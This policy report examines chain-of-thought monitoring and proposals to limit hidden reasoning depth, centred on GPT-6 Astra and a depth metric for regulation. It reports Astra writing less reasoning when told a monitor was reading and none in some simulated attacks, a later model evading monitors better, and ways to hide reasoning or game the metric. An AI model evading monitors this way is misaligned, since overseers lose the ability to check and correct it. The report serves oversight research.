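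The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again. Democrats can pass one through the new House on their own, but they will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If Trump vetoes it, they will need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He can also offer the accord as an alternative to a bill.

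A permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause until a new agency exists, and a strong licensing system that Trump opposes therefore all look very unlikely before the next presidential election. Preemption without an end date has also become less likely, because Democratic leaders can decline to bring it to a vote. Incident reporting and NIST standards for agents have better prospects, because members of both parties support them and neither gives the government a new power to stop a model.

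The new committee chairs will not need Trump's signature to investigate. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want the oversight agenda to include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A committee with subpoena power could also demand internal documents about how a company's newest model reasons.

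## GPT-6 Astra and the argument that long hidden reasoning is a developer's choice

The laws and bills described so far would mostly leave developers free to decide how their models reason. Some safety researchers think this decision is the best one to regulate, because a company has to make it deliberately and only a few companies can. The argument was largely theoretical until 1 September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had given its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, a design that lets it reason for longer before writing anything down. OpenAI launched the model two days later.

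### Four premises

The case for regulating the design depends on four premises:

1. An agent needs many dependent steps of reasoning to work out an elaborate secret plan, such as how to escape its developer's control.
2. Today's models have to write most of a chain that long as text, where a monitor can read it.
3. A model can reason at length without readable text mainly if its developer builds it to.
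4. Only a few developers can build such a model at the frontier.

If these are all true, a rule on one design decision at a handful of companies could prevent much of the danger from agents that plan in secret. The rule could still allow hidden reasoning, as long as each stretch was too short for an elaborate plan.

The theory of planning supports the first premise, but some serious harms may not need much planning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks probably require hard reasoning, especially if a model has to plan ahead and avoid detection. But they call the question open and expect more exceptions as people trust agents with higher-stakes tasks. For example, an agent that already controls a hospital's drug orders could kill someone without much of a plan. The online analysis *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a rogue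 agent only needs to work out, in one stretch of hidden reasoning, how to get some unmonitored time. It can do the rest of its planning then.

The second premise is true of standard transformers, but a monitor could read every useful note an agent writes and still not learn what the reasoning is for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, compares the chain of thought to the notebook of a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read it. The revolutionary can still use the notebook for train times and the price of eggs, as long as it doesn't mention the revolution.

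### Where the argument comes from

OpenAI has relied on reading chains of thought since it began building reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls this the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users to protect it from pressure to make it presentable. OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training on the text, but Pachocki calls that reason secondary.

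Other researchers were testing whether the written reasoning could be relied on in this way. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and others altered models' written reasoning to see whether the answers changed, which would show that the reasoning affected them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini as it worked on coding tasks. They found that reading the chain of thought could catch cheating far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. The weaker model's success matters for regulation because inspectors will often have weaker models than the companies they inspect.

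The position paper by Korbak and colleagues brought these ideas together in July 2025. It supplied the architectural argument for the second premise and listed new architectures among the threats to monitoring. Pachocki was a co-author, as were Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became three of the most prominent critics of Astra's reported design. The paper asked frontier developers to create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

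Korbak and colleagues made only a mild request about architecture. They wrote that a developer "might consider whether to proceed" with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and should document its decision in the system card if it releases the model. They also accepted that a company might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought could hinder better safety methods, and recommended monitoring it only as an addition to other research.

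Some people have since treated the norm as much stricter. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. The position paper set no such redline, so anyone who wants a binding rule on architecture has to argue for more than its signatories agreed to.

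Later work came closer to making readable reasoning a requirement. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concluded that such safety cases would work only if the most advanced systems kept monitorable chains of thought, or if another model could translate their reasoning into text. Developers would also need to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe using only single forward passes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed easily computed scores for how legible the reasoning is and how much of it appears in the text. OpenAI published its own tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025, so by Astra's launch it could measure at least part of what the position paper had recommended that developers report.

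### How a looped transformer works

In an ordinary transformer with four layers, a vector enters at layer 1, passes through layers 2 and 3, and leaves layer 4 as a prediction of the next token. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, explains looping with a small change to this example. When the vector leaves layer 3, the program sends it back to layer 2. After three passes through layers 2 and 3, it continues to layer 4. The full path is 1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4, so a network with four layers of weights does eight layers of processing.

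The model then writes a token, and the next forward pass begins. Nothing in the basic design lets it postpone the token indefinitely.

This is the main difference from full latent reasoning, in which the model's final vector replaces the token as the input for the next step. If the middle 80 layers of the earlier 100-layer model run twice, one pass takes 10 + 80 + 80 + 10 = 180 layer-steps, and the model still has to produce a token at the end. If the developer instead lets the model pass vectors back to itself for 1,000 steps, it can run 100,000 layer-steps before it produces a token.

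Looping appeals to developers because, as Hashim describes it, they get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn writes that the method uses less computing power for each prompt, but this is true only in comparison with a larger model of similar ability. Running a layer twice takes about as much arithmetic as running two layers, so the saving comes mostly from storing and moving fewer weights. Astral Codex Ten adds that repeating a layer improves a model less than adding a new one, because the repeated layer applies the same knowledge again and gives the network no room for more.

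The post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a possible exception to the limit on hidden steps. A looped model can save memory by reusing the storage that holds its vectors from earlier tokens. An early loop on a new token may then read what a late loop produced for a previous one. Information could return to an earlier stage at each new token without becoming text, which cannot happen in an ordinary transformer. Even a model with two loops per token could, in principle, run a very long chain of hidden steps this way.

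### What The Information reported

The article, by Amir Efrati, relied on an unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development". According to the passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI had improved Astra's answers by using recurrent depth, another name for looping, which would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The article added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were worried about developers that might "adopt and supercharge" the technique.

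Efrati also reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. This detail received less attention than the rest, but it matters most to the question of choice because it implies that someone at OpenAI knew about the trade-off and decided how much to use the technique.

The article linked the method to a 2025 research paper by Jonas Geiping and others, which the July position paper had cited as a design that could threaten monitoring. The resemblance does not prove that Astra works in the same way. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article that relays TechCrunch's coverage, says The Information also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique. This is a third-hand account of an unnamed source's claim, and even if accurate, it would not show that either company had used the technique.

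### What OpenAI has confirmed

Pachocki replied on social media about four hours after the article appeared. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but attributed this to causes that do not depend on changes in architecture.

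The statement neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to it. Press accounts of OpenAI's position differ. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of the looped design, which would amount to confirming that Astra uses it. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, citing Axios, reports in *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować* that OpenAI disputes The Information's findings. It also reports that OpenAI admits Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says this was unintentional. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI accepts that it used some looping but rejects the claim that looping made Astra harder to monitor.

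Several facts that would settle the matter do not appear to be public:

- how many times Astra's layers repeat, if they repeat at all
- whether OpenAI trained the model to use more loops than it now runs
- how Astra stores vectors between tokens
- how deep GPT-4 was, and what Pachocki counts as a step
- when OpenAI chose the design, and what it knew then about the effect on monitoring

### What a factor of two means

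OpenAI never published the number of layers in GPT-4, but Astral Codex Ten uses 120 as an illustration. If that were right, and if Pachocki was counting layers, Astra's depth could be anywhere from 60 to 240 layers. The guess in the analysis of Astra's recurrent architecture is that the model has three or four loops and that one pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

At that depth, Astra would be far from a model that reasons in vectors for thousands of steps, but doubling the layers may still have a noticeable effect. The same analysis cites experiments on openly available models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the "no-CoT time horizon". This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete without writing any reasoning. At that rate, a model with twice the layers would have roughly six times the horizon. The experiments had several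 confounding factors, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones, so six is a rough upper guess.

Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the position paper, questions whether a limit of this size offers much protection. Experts in circuit complexity, the theory behind the claim that shallow networks cannot plan, told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. Irving considers a limit that allows hundreds of layers before each token "a fake bound". His objection applies to ordinary deep transformers as well as looped ones. If he is right, the second premise is weaker than it looks, and a rule that only kept models near GPT-4's depth would guarantee less than its supporters hope.

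Greenblatt was not reassured either. He welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that OpenAI could have a "dial" that it has set low for now and could easily turn up. He asked whether a little extra training would let Astra use many more loops, whether its hidden reasoning was already above trend, and whether the new design made it natural to add much more depth to the next model. A model trained by Geiping and others had such a dial. It rarely ran for as many as 64 loops during training, yet could use 64 effectively once trained. An ordinary transformer has no such setting, and a developer who wants a deeper one has to spend the extra compute throughout training.

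### Astra's results on monitoring

Whatever the cause, OpenAI's own tests found a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

A set of more than 13,000 tasks measured chain-of-thought controllability, a model's ability to change the form or content of its written reasoning on request. A high score is a concern for monitoring because the same skill could help a model disguise its reasoning. Financial Express reports in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* that Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases when its chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. The figure was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading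 it. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning at all.

According to Mowshowitz, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra has a time horizon of about 30 minutes on maths problems. He would have expected five to nine minutes from the model's general ability. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. If the estimate is even roughly right, it suggests that Astra's hidden reasoning is above trend, as Greenblatt had asked, but it doesn't show that looping is the reason.

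*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports some reassuring results. OpenAI has seen no evidence of the model concealing hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. When the company asked Astra to solve secret maths problems while doing something else, a monitor that could see both reasoning and actions always noticed. Most of the worrying findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

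These results support the second premise for now. When a task requires written reasoning, Astra apparently cannot hide that it is doing the task. The evidence that Astra is better behaved is weaker, because some of it comes from monitors that read its chain of thought, and Astra has become better at controlling what it writes there. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

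Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and said that neither architecture nor direct pressure on the chain of thought had caused it. Mowshowitz thinks the drop is too large for that explanation and suspects another cause, possibly looping. Pachocki's September essay did not include architecture in its list of causes, but in November OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does better pretraining. The November finding makes it more plausible that Astra's design contributed to the drop, but does not establish by how much.

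### Alarm and reassurance

Greenblatt's first reaction was that Astra "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was responding to the article before OpenAI had published its results, and he noted that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited. He most feared a gradual progression towards models that reason almost entirely in vectors. He had just worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which depended heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and he thought hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined it.

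Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was "extremely concerned" for a similar reason. If OpenAI takes the technique further, he wrote, it could choose to massively increase the recurrence and destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but said the industry was already in "something of a race to the bottom". He urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications. His colleague Thomas Larsen called the original report very bad if true, then called Pachocki's clarification great news.

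Others thought the alarm was excessive from the start. A researcher who posts as xuan pointed out that looped transformers had been around for several years and let a model do more in a pass without removing the chain of thought. xuan would have worried more about a model that ran the equivalent of 100 passes before each token. Another commentator, thebes, argued that effective depth matters much more than how a developer achieves it, so a 32-layer network that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer network that runs once. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers either, but he considered the risk of a slippery slope "super bad".

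Two OpenAI employees questioned the goal of preserving readable reasoning. Joshua Achiam wrote that chains of thought were always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop, and that any strategy that depends on them is doomed. A colleague who posts as roon agreed, and predicted that within a year researchers would be monitoring models better by reading their internal signals. Greenblatt doubted that such tools would be ready so soon. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that even if readable reasoning will break eventually, that is a poor reason to break it early, when nobody has a replacement. Shavit's point seems right for the next few years, but Achiam's is a good reason not to base an entire safety policy on readable text.

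Pachocki's figure, if accurate, addresses most of the alarm about Astra itself but not the worry about precedent, which several of the experts Kahn interviewed considered the main problem. They expected other companies to copy the technique and expand it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. The public also cannot check the figure. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI after working on AI policy, thought the panic showed the need for legally required audits.

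### How the premises hold up

Astra gives the third premise its best support so far. If The Information's account is correct, OpenAI decided whether to use looping, and how much, with monitoring in mind. A rule could have applied to both decisions. The company says it did not intend the loss of visible reasoning, but it may still have chosen the design deliberately.

No public account gives the date of the decision, but it must have come before the training in which Astra learned to use its loops, because a network cannot learn to use loops it does not have. A regulator could therefore have asked about the design before OpenAI paid for that training. Asking once would not be enough if a company can raise the number of loops after training. The regulator would also need to know how many loops the model could use and how many it uses in each product.

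The premise is less secure in one respect. Pachocki reports that improved pretraining has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning", so some hidden ability arrives even if a developer does not change the architecture. This growth has not so far produced long chains of hidden steps, so "mainly" still seems justified.

The fourth premise seems true but less helpful than it first appears. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but academics have published work on the method, looped transformers, since 2023. If a company learns that a rival has made its model cheaper or better this way, it has an obvious motive to follow. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, accuses OpenAI of having "fired the starting gun" on a race. Having few competitors makes a rule easier to supervise, but it doesn't make any one of them more willing to hold back alone.

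Technical limits may slow such a race. Astral Codex Ten argues that with a fixed computing budget, more loops per token mean fewer tokens, so beyond some point extra loops stop helping. Developers also cannot yet train a frontier model to loop until it has solved a problem, partly because models learn to reason from human text. These limits depend on current methods, and a company that found a way around them would have little reason to announce it. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects that responsible developers will soon find they cannot safely go further without better monitoring. That would restrain only companies willing to stop when their monitors failed.

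Gradual increases in depth are the hardest problem for a rule. OpenAI can fairly say that Astra is no deeper than an ordinary transformer that nobody would have objected to. If each of the next five generations of models doubles the depth of the one before, the last will be 32 times as deep as today's models, yet each developer could say that its own model was only twice as deep as its predecessor. In the Astra system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it does not state the limit. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

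## Measuring hidden reasoning with opaque serial depth

A rule to stop each generation of models from being twice as deep as the last requires a measure of depth that every company calculates the same way. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 does not provide one, because he did not explain how he measured depth. Counting layers would not work either, because "layer" has no fixed definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask, for example, whether a step that only rescales the numbers is a layer of its own or part of its neighbour. In March 2026 they proposed a definition of depth that avoids having to decide what counts as a layer. Redwood Research published a more specific version on its blog on 10 September, a week after Astra's launch, and later released it as a paper.

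### The computation as a circuit

The definition comes from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much work a problem takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent the model's whole computation as a circuit. Each gate performs one simple operation on at most two numbers and passes the result on. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A million multiplications done in parallel add only one to the depth, because none of them needs another's result.

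Sums require more depth. To add eight numbers, a circuit adds them in four pairs, then adds the four results in two pairs, then adds the last two results, for a depth of three. Adding *n* numbers takes a depth of ⌈log₂ *n*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and replaces any negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 2. The second layer multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and replaces negatives with zero (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

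A language model runs once per token. These runs can be joined into one large circuit, with some points, normally the tokens, marked as readable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next. For a standard transformer, that is the depth of a single forward pass. For a model that reasons in vectors, the path continues through every step of reasoning.

Many different circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest. It has to limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any model. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is practically impossible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function within the size limit is an upper bound.

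A law that limits opaque serial depth would have to make the developer produce a circuit showing that its model is below the limit. One sufficiently shallow circuit is enough to prove this, whereas a regulator could almost never prove that a model is above the limit, because someone might later find a shallower circuit.

### What counts as a readable step

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that deciding this involves "significant judgment calls". They suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or considering what training encouraged the model to produce there. If the developer trained the model to imitate human writing at that point, the information there is probably readable, unless later training strongly encouraged something else.

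Redwood's measure, NLS depth, builds on the second approach. Sheffield and colleagues count a step as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text.
- Virtually every token the model can output there got its meaning from that pretraining, or has a specific meaning that people understand, such as a marker for the end of the text.
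- The developer has not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.

They also exclude any step that the training algorithm treats as a continuous quantity. A standard model makes an all-or-nothing choice when it picks a token, and the algorithm cannot trace an error in a later pass back through that choice. If it could, it might gradually adjust the step into whatever most helped the next pass, even if the result meant nothing to a person.

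The second condition excludes vectors and also discrete tokens that have no human meaning. Some researchers have trained models to reason in extra tokens of this kind, a method called abstract chain of thought. NLS depth counts these tokens as opaque, so each one adds another forward pass to the path. Blending the vectors of several possible words and feeding the mixture back to the model has the same effect.

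The condition about data types is the hardest for a regulator to apply, because it depends on how the developer trained the model. Sheffield and colleagues consider a simpler rule, under which any point where the model outputs only a few bits would count as readable. An inspector could check this without knowing anything about training, but abstract chain of thought would also count as readable. They prefer their own condition because they think people could apply it fairly.

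### The formula and a worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The width is how many numbers each internal vector holds, and the context length is how many tokens the model can take in at once. The logarithms come from sums. Each layer repeatedly multiplies a vector by a table of weights, and each number in the result is a sum over the whole vector. Attention also sums over the tokens in the context. The 17 covers smaller operations and assumes the proportions of a typical transformer.

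Suppose a model has 120 layers, a width of 16,384 (2¹⁴) and a context of 1,048,576 tokens (2²⁰). Each layer has a depth of 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93, so the whole model has a depth of 120 × 93 = 11,160. Doubling the context would add 120, doubling the width would add 480, and doubling the number of layers would add 11,160.

| Design, with the same width and context | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
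| 120 layers, run once | 120 × 93 | 11,160 |
| 60-layer block, run twice | 2 × 60 × 93 | 11,160 |
| 60-layer block, run four times | 4 × 60 × 93 | 22,320 |
| 120 layers, 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 1,000 × 120 × 93 | 11,160,000 |

A looped model therefore has the same depth as an ordinary model that applies the same number of layers in sequence. The last row shows the design from the earlier example, in which a company's next coding agent passes vectors back to itself for 1,000 steps. Its depth is a thousand times that of the first model.

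The formula gives a result close to that of a detailed count, at least for one small model. Google's Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context of 32,768 tokens, for which the formula gives 26 × 76 = 1,976. Sheffield and colleagues counted operation by operation for the same model and got 1,954: 73 for each of the 22 layers that use only the last 512 tokens, 79 for each of the four that use the whole context, and 32 for producing the token.

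For the same model, however, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. Their rules allow fewer kinds of gate than Redwood's, and Redwood's count also uses shortcuts, such as packing two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit number and merging successive operations into one gate. A law that set a maximum depth of 4,000 without specifying the method would leave it unclear whether this model was legal.

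### Where a legal threshold could sit

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that reasons in text and has an NLS depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had a depth more than twice that.

Depth has also grown slowly, rising in open models roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. A standard rule for efficient training is to increase that number with the square root of training compute, so depth should grow with the eighth root of compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years. This estimate extrapolates from open models, and a developer of closed models could have departed from the trend without outsiders noticing.

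The next table applies three possible limits to the illustrative model. A "pass" is one run through all 120 layers, and its result goes to the next pass as vectors instead of tokens.

| Limit on NLS depth | Most runs of the 60-layer block | Most passes without a readable token |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 34,000 | 6 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 17 | 8 |

A limit of 17,000 would leave the deepest open models almost no room to grow, so it would soon restrict ordinary scaling. If depth grows by a factor of 1.22 a year, a model at 17,000 today would reach 34,000 in about three and a half years and 100,000 in about nine. The exact limit hardly matters for a rule against long reasoning in vectors, because all three would prohibit the agent with 1,000 latent steps, which exceeds even the loosest by a factor of more than 100.

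The exact limit matters a great deal for looped models, which have no such gap. A limit of 34,000 would allow six runs of the block but not seven, although the two models would be very similar. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that looped models are less clearly separate from today's designs. They still consider depth a decent guide to how worrying such a model is, because doubling depth by looping is equivalent to years of normal growth.

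A limit that permits existing models also would not resolve Irving's objection to bounds that allow hundreds of layers before each token. At a serial depth of 93 per layer, a depth of 34,000 corresponds to about 365 layers. A limit low enough to satisfy him would prohibit models that companies already sell.

Legislators would also need to be careful about units. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, Fabien Roger counts four serial operations per layer, or about 400 for a forward pass of OpenAI's GPT-3. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* uses his cut-off of 100,000 "heavy" serial operations to define the current text-based approach. That cut-off would allow 250 passes of GPT-3 without readable text. In Redwood's units, one pass of GPT-3 has a depth of about 8,000, so the same limit of 100,000 would allow only 12 passes.

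The law would also have to specify which depth it limits, because a looped model might run its block twice for an easy question and 20 times for a hard one. Sheffield and colleagues think the most important figure is the maximum depth a company uses in practice. They would also like to know the greatest depth at which the model could readily work well, which would show whether a developer had chosen a low setting that it could later raise. A limit on actual use would need continuing checks. A limit on the model's potential depth would be harder to evade, but a developer might not know that depth before training.

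### Two models with surprisingly high scores

Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, have much more NLS depth per layer than their competitors, but for quite different reasons.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers, twice in each of its 61 layers. Each rescaling has a depth of about 100, so together they contribute about 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200. The rescalings work on only 16 numbers at a time and use no learned weights, so they could not carry out meaningful hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the high score a flaw in their definition. Ignoring the rescalings shortens the deepest path by only 25%, presumably because the circuit contains other long paths.

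They suggest granting an exception in such cases, which a company could justify by revealing only how much arithmetic the operation uses and how many learned weights it has. They also consider enlarging the gates from 32 to 256 bits, which would let one gate do the whole rescaling. But this would require other changes to the definition, and a larger table would cause the same problem again. A better measure might give less weight to paths that involve very little computing, but nobody has worked out how to do this yet.

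Kimi-K3's score is harder to dismiss. Some of its attention layers keep a running summary in vectors and update it with every token. If these updates could only be computed one after another, the model's serial depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text. An equivalent calculation can do much of the work in parallel, so the depth increases moderately. Sheffield and colleagues consider Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning, though probably less so than an ordinary transformer that reached the same depth by stacking layers.

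They defend the measure by arguing that both errors are small compared with the jump to reasoning in vectors. That is convincing for a limit of 100,000. But with a limit near 17,000, the regulator would have to decide whether DeepSeek deserves an exception and Kimi doesn't, and the companies would argue about it.

### Memory and groups of agents

Vectors that an agent saves and reloads later count towards its depth. Suppose the agent from the earlier example works for 40 hours and starts a new session every hour. If it passes a written summary to the next session, its depth stays at 11,160. If it passes vectors instead, and each session builds on the ones before, its depth reaches 40 × 11,160 = 446,400.

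Nobody can calculate that total from the architecture alone, because it depends on how long the customer runs the agent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the depth of a system with permanent unreadable memory as unbounded. A developer could fix a figure in advance only by limiting how many times the agent can build on its own saved vectors. Sheffield and colleagues mention the option of exempting very slow loops, such as one step a day or a week, because rapid ones are more worrying. But they keep slow loops in the main definition because they find it "scary" to train a model to store and fetch information that people can't understand.

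The measure is weaker for groups of agents. If ordinary text-based agents started sending each other vectors, the chain of messages would become opaque and the depth would rise. But agents that already reason at length in vectors can start exchanging them with little increase in depth. A group as large as the one on July's message board could do about 1,200 times as much hidden computation as one agent, with almost the same depth.

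Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also measuring the total arithmetic done by any group of models that interact without readable text. This measure is useful mainly for detecting enormous jumps, because even an ordinary model does a lot of parallel arithmetic in a single pass, and that amount is growing much faster than depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that agents could also share parts of the memory that holds their vectors from earlier tokens. Such sharing might be a worrying channel of communication yet add little depth, so companies would have to report it separately.

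### Written reasoning that people can't understand

A model's NLS depth does not change if reinforcement learning turns its chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure that is available before training, when no company can know how readable the text will be. They also expect researchers to find it easier to keep written reasoning honest if models remain shallow.

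They considered requiring the chain of thought to stay grammatical and readable, but they weakly believe that this requirement would be a bad idea. A company could meet it by training the chain of thought to look like clean English, which might make the text less truthful.

A stricter test would have another model reword the reasoning every few steps. If the first model's performance doesn't drop, it probably isn't relying on a second message in the choice of words. Existing research suggests that rewording moderately reduces performance unless developers train models to cope with it. The test also requires a finished model, and frequent rewording would add a lot to running costs. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies measure the effect of rewording, but they leave it out of the definition.

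There is another gap for text diffusion models, which produce many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, NLS depth is low, even if each round rewrites 10,000 tokens in an order that no reader could follow. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that such reasoning would be much harder to read than an ordinary chain of thought. Limiting how much text a model can output in one pass would address this, and they do not expect such a limit to burden developers much. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that carries vectors as well as tokens between rounds, already counts as deep.

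### Rewriting a design to lower its score

Once a law attaches consequences to a number, companies will look for ways to reduce it. Sheffield and colleagues describe one way to disguise hidden reasoning. A developer could take a model that reasons in vectors and add two translators between its steps, one turning the vectors into text and the other turning the text back into vectors. Every step would then begin and end with text. But if the text is long enough for the second translator to recover the vectors almost perfectly, the model can reason as before. The developer might even remove the translators later and describe the change as a speed improvement.

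The condition about data types excludes this design because the developer trained the words to encode vectors. A regulator would need to see the training recipe to know that, since the architecture alone appears to have a readable step.

A company can also lower its score without deception, for example if its mathematicians find a shallower circuit for an existing model. The reported depth would then fall even though the model hadn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of that of a model whose design is public, with equal effort spent on optimising both circuits. A shortcut that halves both depths then leaves the ratio the same. Sheffield and colleagues don't allow a company to substitute a smaller model that merely gets the same test results.

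A developer might also move hidden computation outside what counts as the AI system. Some designs update the network's weights during a task, which usually adds to its depth, but updates between tasks count as training and don't add to it. A company could therefore split one long job into hundreds of short tasks and use the weights to carry information from one to the next. Sheffield and colleagues say that weight updates used this way would count toward depth, but a regulator would have to decide when routine training had become part of the reasoning.

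The most practical loophole may be to train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one. The shallow model could learn skills it would not have developed under monitoring, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought, and measuring its depth would not reveal this. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose when they train a model this way. A limit on released products alone would not prevent this training, since the company could keep the deep model for internal use.

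### Checking a figure without seeing the design

Companies treat their architectures as trade secrets, and an outsider cannot determine a model's depth from its answers. Redwood Research suggests that an evaluator could verify this depth without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements directly to the evaluator.

The company would first publish its method and use it to calculate the depth of several open-weight models, so that anyone could repeat the calculations and check whether it had applied the method correctly. It would then apply the method to its own model and publish the ratio of that model's depth to an open model's. For example, it might report that its model is 1.2 times as deep as an open model with a depth of 10,000. The evaluator could separately ask engineers how many times any layers repeat, whether vectors pass from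 the top of the network back to the bottom, and what the agents store between sessions. If an engineer described a block that runs ten times, the evaluator would have good reason to doubt the reported ratio.

This would probably expose a large false claim, because a switch to latent reasoning would be difficult to hide from the many engineers who work on a frontier model. It is much less suited to distinguishing 1.2 from 1.5, especially if the company removes details from the published method to protect its secrets, as Redwood Research would allow. Employees would also need legal protection before they contradicted their employer.

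A government inspector could get better evidence with the calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released. It works from the code that defines a network, needs no trained weights and takes a few seconds, whereas a hand calculation takes several hours. The inspector could run it on the company's premises and leave with only the result. The calculator overestimates depth by about 28% for the Gemma 3 models, which is acceptable if the company's figure is well below the limit. But it covers only some of the operations in one programming framework, so a new architecture might need formulas worked out by hand.

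The inspector would also have to confirm that the company actually runs this code, and return whenever the company changes the number of loops or how its agents store memory. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments build the infrastructure for this kind of verification now, before deciding whether to adopt a policy that needs it.

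## Whether limiting architecture would keep reasoning readable

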